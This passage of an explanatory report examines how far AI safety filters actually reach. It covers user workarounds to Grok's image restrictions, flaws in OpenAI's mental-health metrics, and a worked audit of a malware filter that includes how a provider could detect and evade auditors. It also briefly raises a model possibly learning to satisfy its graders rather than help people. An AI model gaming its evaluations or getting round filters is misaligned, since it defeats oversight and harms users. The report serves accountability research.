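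Reuters sent both batches after X had announced the January restrictions, so the effect of the restrictions can't be measured without an earlier batch for comparison, and there isn't one. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta declined the same or nearly the same requests, so other companies' safeguards could block such requests. Grok's 24 failures to comply weren't all clear refusals. Only seven came with a message calling the request inappropriate, and some of the others were generic errors or no response at all.

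Grok's chatbot was still complying with most of Reuters' requests when the public account alone would have made the problem look mostly solved. The account was a poor proxy for Grok's other products because X's restrictions applied mainly to it. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that researchers could get round the restrictions by using Grok's website or its separate image tool.

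Some users may have moved from the account to the app or website, but nobody outside xAI can measure how many. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* notes that Grok's website keeps images private by default and doesn't show when users made them, so even the public ones can't easily be used to track changes over time.

### OpenAI's claim about mental health responses

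In an October 2025 post, OpenAI said that an update had reduced ChatGPT's undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The post's three kinds of evidence use different conversations and two older models. The table's last column is calculated from the share of replies that passed each test.

| Topic | Fall in live traffic, compared with GPT-5 of 15 August | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Fall in automated tests, compared with the previous GPT-5 |
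|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 94% |

The headline figures are before-and-after comparisons of live traffic. In addition to the new model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It credits the improvement on suicide and self-harm to the new model and additional safeguards together, so the effect of each can't be determined from that figure.

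The post doesn't give the rates behind the percentages. A 65% reduction could be a drop from 20% of responses to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. Any response that does "not fully comply" with OpenAI's guidelines counts as undesired, so the category could include both dangerous advice and minor omissions. OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned to satisfy the guidelines better than it learned to help people.

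The automated tests also exaggerate the improvement because of how their cases were chosen. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and that language models graded the replies. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 100 of 10,000 conversations, but on different ones. On a test made from the old model's 100 failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 100%, even though they fail equally often overall. OpenAI acknowledges that the tests' error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

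Scores also improved on topics the announcement did not cover. Failures on a test of exploitative sexual content fell by 58%, compared with 47% and 44% on the two older self-harm tests. The update may therefore have made the model more cautious in general, and the work on mental health may explain only part of the improvement on the self-harm tests. General caution is less likely to explain the results on the two new tests, for mental health and emotional reliance, where failures fell by roughly 90% and 95%.

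The clinicians provide the most independent evidence, although some in the same network also helped write the ideal responses. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, so their results don't test whether it improved by 65% over the August version of GPT-5. Their results are also hard to judge without the underlying rates. If each model wrote half of the 677 responses about psychosis and similar conditions, a fall from 50% to 30.5% would be far larger than chance would explain, but a fall from 10% to 6.1% might not be. The conversations were chosen to be difficult, so the higher rates are more likely, and the improvement over GPT-4o is probably real.

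OpenAI could now produce better evidence by running both versions of GPT-5 on the same random sample of August conversations and having clinicians grade the replies without knowing which version produced them. That would isolate the model's contribution, but it would not show whether users were better off. Platformer hoped at the time that OpenAI would publish data within a year on whether the harms themselves had become less common.

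Later figures from Williams and colleagues cover only the models' replies. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, replies that encouraged harmful emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000. Replies that reinforced delusional or manic beliefs rose from 3.5 to 5.2, but the lower rate represents only about seven replies, so that increase could be chance. The increase in replies encouraging emotional reliance is too large to be sampling error. It doesn't refute the October claim, because these were "Thinking" models and the October update was to the faster default model. Like any before-and-after change, it could also have other causes, such as different users or a new system prompt.

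## How should an audit of safeguard reach be designed?

OpenAI wrote the guidelines, chose the conversations and published the results behind its claim about mental health responses. An auditor has to check such a claim independently. Reach is easier to audit than effectiveness because the auditor only has to establish whether a filter was on for a given request, not estimate what would have happened without it.

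The example below follows one audit from start to finish, using invented figures. A provider runs a consumer app and an API, sells its model through a cloud reseller, and has an internal platform where its staff use AI agents. It advertises that its malware filter, which blocks requests for help writing malicious software, "protects people wherever they use our models".

### Stating the claim and listing the deployments

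The advertised claim is too vague to test, so the auditor and the provider agree on a version that could turn out to be false: "In March, the malware filter was on and working for at least 95% of all requests to our models." A separate test measures how many real malware requests the filter recognises.

The auditor then asks for a list of deployments and compares it with records that other departments keep for other purposes, such as bills, computing records and reseller contracts. The provider lists four deployments, but the bills show that 3% of requests went to a model version that isn't in any of them, a preview that a few business partners use through the API. The team that wrote the list didn't run the preview and left it out by mistake.

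An audit can correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled but miss a riskier version elsewhere in the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake portfolio blindness.

The auditor also needs to know how much traffic each deployment handles. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask model hosts for total usage and a breakdown by sector, but note that companies may consider these figures commercially sensitive. An auditor can partly avoid this problem by publishing only each deployment's share of traffic.

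Next, the auditor splits the deployments into groups wherever the filter's settings might differ. The partner previews get their own group, and so do the reseller's customers who have changed the default settings. Without these groups, a random sample of 2,400 requests would include only about 72 from the previews. With six groups, the auditor can sample 400 requests from each, for a margin of error of at most five percentage points per group.

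### Checking that the filter is on

For each sampled request, the auditor looks up the model version, the settings and the filter's decision. The auditor doesn't need the text of the request, so this step can include customers whose conversations the provider doesn't store, as long as the provider records that the filter ran.

An "enabled" setting is weaker evidence than a recorded decision, because the setting shows only what should have happened. The auditor therefore also inspects the live configuration behind some of the requests. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies may change filter thresholds or route some users to another model at certain times of day, so the sample has to cover the whole month and all hours.

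In the ordinary API group, 32 of the 400 requests have no filter decision. All 32 came through an old version of the API that some customers still use.

### Testing whether it acts

A filter can be on and still do nothing, for example if the software lets a request through whenever the filter takes too long to respond. To find such faults, the auditor sends agreed test messages through the live services. These are harmless texts that the filter has to treat as dangerous, like the harmless file that antivirus companies have long had their scanners report as a virus. If a test message gets an ordinary reply, the filter failed, and nobody has to argue about whether the message was really dangerous.

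The same idea helps where realistic tests would be illegal. Kale and colleagues explain that AI developers can use digital fingerprints of known child abuse images but generally can't access the images themselves. A provider could add the fingerprint of a harmless photo to its list, and the auditor could upload that photo. This would show whether fingerprint matching is on, but not whether the model can generate new abuse images.

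How many messages does the auditor need? By the rule of three, about 300 independent trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Messages from one account are not independent, though. If a faulty server handles all of an account's traffic, all its messages fail together. The design effect measures how many more trials this makes necessary:

**design effect = 1 + (trials per account − 1) × within-account correlation**

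The correlation is 0 if one result doesn't help predict the others from the same account, and 1 if all results from the same account always match. With 20 trials per account and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the auditor needs about 870 trials instead of 300.

| Trials per account | Design effect | Trials needed | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 300 | 300 |
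| 5 | 1.4 | 420 | 84 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 870 | 44 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 1,770 | 36 |

Going from 20 to 50 trials per account doubles the total number of messages but reduces the number of accounts needed by only eight. At a correlation of 0.1, the auditor needs at least 30 accounts however many messages each one sends. The correlation has to come from a pilot or an earlier audit, because a run without failures can't show how failures cluster.

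These numbers apply to each group separately. If the groups were pooled, hundreds of successful tests in the app could hide a broken filter on the agent platform. The filter is off throughout the previews, so the audit needs to test only the other five groups, using about 4,400 messages from 220 accounts in total.

A provider could fairly object to a rule that allows no failures. A filter that fails on 0.2% of messages, well within the 1% limit, has only a 55% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. With 1,000 independent trials, the auditor could allow up to four failures and still support a failure rate below 1%, and the same filter would pass about 95% of the time. At a design effect of 2.9, matching 1,000 independent trials would take 2,900 messages per group.

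### Weighting the results by use

For each group, the auditor multiplies the group's share of all requests by the share of those requests that had the filter on and by the share of test messages that the filter caught.

| Group | Share of all requests | Filter on | Tests caught | Working filter, as share of all requests | Share of malware requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 55% | 100% | 100% | 55.0% | 40% |
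| API, ordinary | 20% | 92% | 100% | 18.4% | 25% |
| API, partner previews | 3% | 0% | not tested | 0% | 5% |
| Reseller, default settings | 9% | 100% | 100% | 9.0% | 5% |
| Reseller, changed settings | 5% | 40% | 100% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Internal agents | 8% | 70% | 90% | 5.0% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 90% | | 89.4% | 100% |

The filter was on and working for 89.4% of requests, with a sampling error of about one percentage point, so the claim of 95% is false. A plain average of the six groups' "filter on" figures would be 67%, because it would weight the previews as heavily as the app.

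The provider could meet its target without changing anything at the reseller. If it turned the filter on for the previews and for every agent request, and fixed the fault that caused the failed agent tests, the figure would rise to 95.4%.

If the auditor weights the groups by malware requests instead, the working filter covers only 80%. That figure is more relevant to safety but less certain, since the last column depends on finding malware requests in samples of traffic, and some of that traffic isn't stored. The agreed claim was about all requests, so the auditor should use the 89.4% figure to judge whether it is true, but publish both.

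Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. If the provider had refused in this way to let the auditor examine the previews, the auditor would count them as unfiltered. The auditor would also note that the total could be at most 92.4% even if the filter was on, so the claim would fail either way.

### How can the auditor avoid recognition?

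Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. An AI provider could similarly give the agreed messages special treatment, or apply stricter filters to accounts it suspects are the auditor's.

The auditor can check for this by getting a copy of the filter, running blatant malware requests through it offline and keeping the ones it blocks. The auditor then sends those requests through the live services, where they look like any other misuse. If the live filter catches all of the agreed messages but only 90% of these requests, either the provider treats the agreed messages differently or the live filter differs from the copy the provider handed over.

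The accounts also have to look ordinary. The auditor opens them on different dates through the normal sign-up pages, with different payment methods and networks, and uses them for everyday tasks between tests. Some should be months old, because certain safeguards depend on an account's history. A few people at the provider have to know an audit is under way, so nobody reports the auditor to the police. They don't need the account names until the audit ends.

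The auditor can't send messages under another company's reseller settings, so it copies those settings to its own account or asks a few customers to send the messages. On the internal platform, it needs a staff account and can schedule the tests at random times.

### Grading, fixed plans and repeat visits

Agreed messages show whether the filter is working, but not how well it recognises real malware requests. To measure that, the auditor writes realistic requests and has people grade the replies. The graders shouldn't know which product a reply came from or whether the filter was on. Two of them should grade each reply so that the auditor can report how often they agree.

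Suppose the auditor sends 500 such requests with the filter off, and the model gives usable malware in reply to 150. With the filter on, it gives usable malware in reply to 50. The filter prevented 100 of the 150 harmful replies, or 67%. Without this comparison, the provider could say that its product handled 90% of the requests safely and let readers credit the filter with refusals that came from the model's training.

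The auditor should write down the whole analysis plan before the first test. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and criteria for success in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. The auditor also has to decide beforehand how to count unclear cases. For example, if the provider bans a test account after six messages, the other 14 planned trials could count as successes, failures or neither, and either side could choose the answer it likes once it has seen the numbers. The auditor can leave the plan with a third party until the audit ends, so that the provider can't see it and prepare.

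Results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change, for example when the provider replaces the model or the filter. Repeat visits on random days help catch temporary faults. If a filter is broken one day in ten, testing on a single day has a 10% chance of catching the fault, and testing on 12 randomly chosen days has a 72% chance. Daily automated test messages would be cheaper than 12 visits, but people would still have to visit to look for deployments missing from the list.

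### What different levels of access allow

The worked audit assumes that the provider cooperates. With less access, the auditor would have reached weaker conclusions.

| Access | What the auditor could establish | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public accounts | The filter works on the auditor's own accounts in the app, the API and the reseller's default service | Other customers' settings, the previews, the internal agents and every group's share of traffic |
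| Logs | Reach in every group the provider listed, and each group's share of traffic | Deployments missing from the list, and errors in the logs themselves |
| Staff inside the company | Also the previews, the live settings and who can switch the filter off | Well-organised concealment, and records that only the reseller holds |

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. They roughly estimate that an audit at the lowest of their four levels costs $300,000 to $600,000. Such an audit usually takes a few weeks, and the auditor gets API access to several versions of a system, can switch filters on and off, and sees some internal information. Auditors at this level mostly accept the company's statements without checking them, so they can't detect a gap between its documents and what it does. In the example, they would probably have accepted the list of four deployments.

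METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks has been counted among the first audits at this level. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and let it interview key employees.

The next level takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors interview staff from several departments, examine records of decisions, and check that the model they test is the one customers use. The worked audit is closest to this level. Auditors could still miss problems in systems they didn't sample, and a company could deliberately deceive them.

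The two highest levels involve continuous access and are also meant to detect deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered one very difficult and the other infeasible. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. But the limits they describe for the cheaper levels follow from what the auditor can see, and readers can check that reasoning.

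### Independence and payment

A company that pays its auditor can replace it. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the findings, but don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still hope for another contract. Other industries often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to the auditor's independence. AI auditors may struggle to stay below such a limit because so few companies develop the most advanced models, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into other ways to pay them.

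Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies vary. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators embedded in an AI company shouldn't have other significant business with it. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

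METR therefore still depends on the companies' goodwill, but it does criticise them. In May, METR (2026) published its view that a section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. A month later, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't tell from such a post whether the company asked for changes.

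### Confidentiality and users' privacy

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that information a company considers valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which has led to disputes and redactions. An audit of reach can avoid much of this because auditors can count the requests that went through a filter without seeing how the model was built. The auditor can also withhold the exact gaps until the provider has closed them, but withholding the overall percentage would be harder to justify.

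Anthropic has agreed that it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute these without revealing what was removed. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three planned tiers of access need its approval to publish.

Six METR employees have roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data. This restriction protects users, and an audit of reach may need only the records that a filter ran. But if Anthropic counts those records as customer data, METR would have to rely on Anthropic's own totals. If an audit also covers misuse that a filter misses, the provider's reviewers could read the necessary conversations under the auditor's supervision.

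### Do any laws or pledges require it?

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers' safety practices when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that the law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. From 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year. National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the public gets redacted summaries of the audits.

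DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of "compliance" with its section on these frameworks, so the auditor would check that a developer had a suitable framework and followed it. The framework has to cover the use of third parties to assess how effective the developer's safeguards are, but Hunton's list of required contents doesn't include measuring reach. The framework also doesn't cover safeguards, such as alerts to parents, against harms that aren't catastrophic.

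OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes an objection from TechNet, an industry group, that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. The concern is reasonable when judging whether a company manages catastrophic risk well. It applies much less to measuring reach, since two auditors who count the same filter decisions should get the same answer.

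Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models to check compliance when a developer hasn't supplied enough information, or to investigate systemic risks. The AI Office can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began to apply in August 2026. The AI Office could use an evaluation to check where a safeguard is switched on, but Article 92 doesn't require it to do so or require developers to publish the answer.

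California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would set up state enrolment for AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct. This could help a developer's customers judge whether an audit is trustworthy, but the bill doesn't require developers to commission audits or specify that an audit must measure reach.

The companies' own commitments, all of them voluntary, offer more access. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. At the White House that month, OpenAI also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

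The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with its four embedded evaluators but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. The projects are brief, the evaluators cannot access OpenAI's internal chat system, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the teams and chooses which employees they can speak to. The magazine has a possible conflict of interest because its parent company has sued OpenAI, but thezvi also reports limits on whom the evaluators can talk to.

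Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Any auditor of reach would need the same right. If a company refused to show the auditor one of its deployments, the auditor could then at least tell readers that the audit's figure was incomplete.

OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use. In the worked example, an audit with that scope would cover only the 8% of requests that come from internal use and would miss the app, the API and the reseller. METR's *Updates* describes an earlier three-week test, by one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee, that found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Such tests are valuable for finding weaknesses, but they don't measure how far safeguards reach.

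None of these laws or pledges requires a developer to measure what share of use its safeguards reach. Illinois may come closest in practice, because if a developer's framework said that a filter against catastrophic misuse would be on for at least 95% of requests, its auditor would have a number to check every year. But a promise of "appropriate" filtering is easier to keep, so developers have little reason to volunteer a number unless regulators or customers ask for one.
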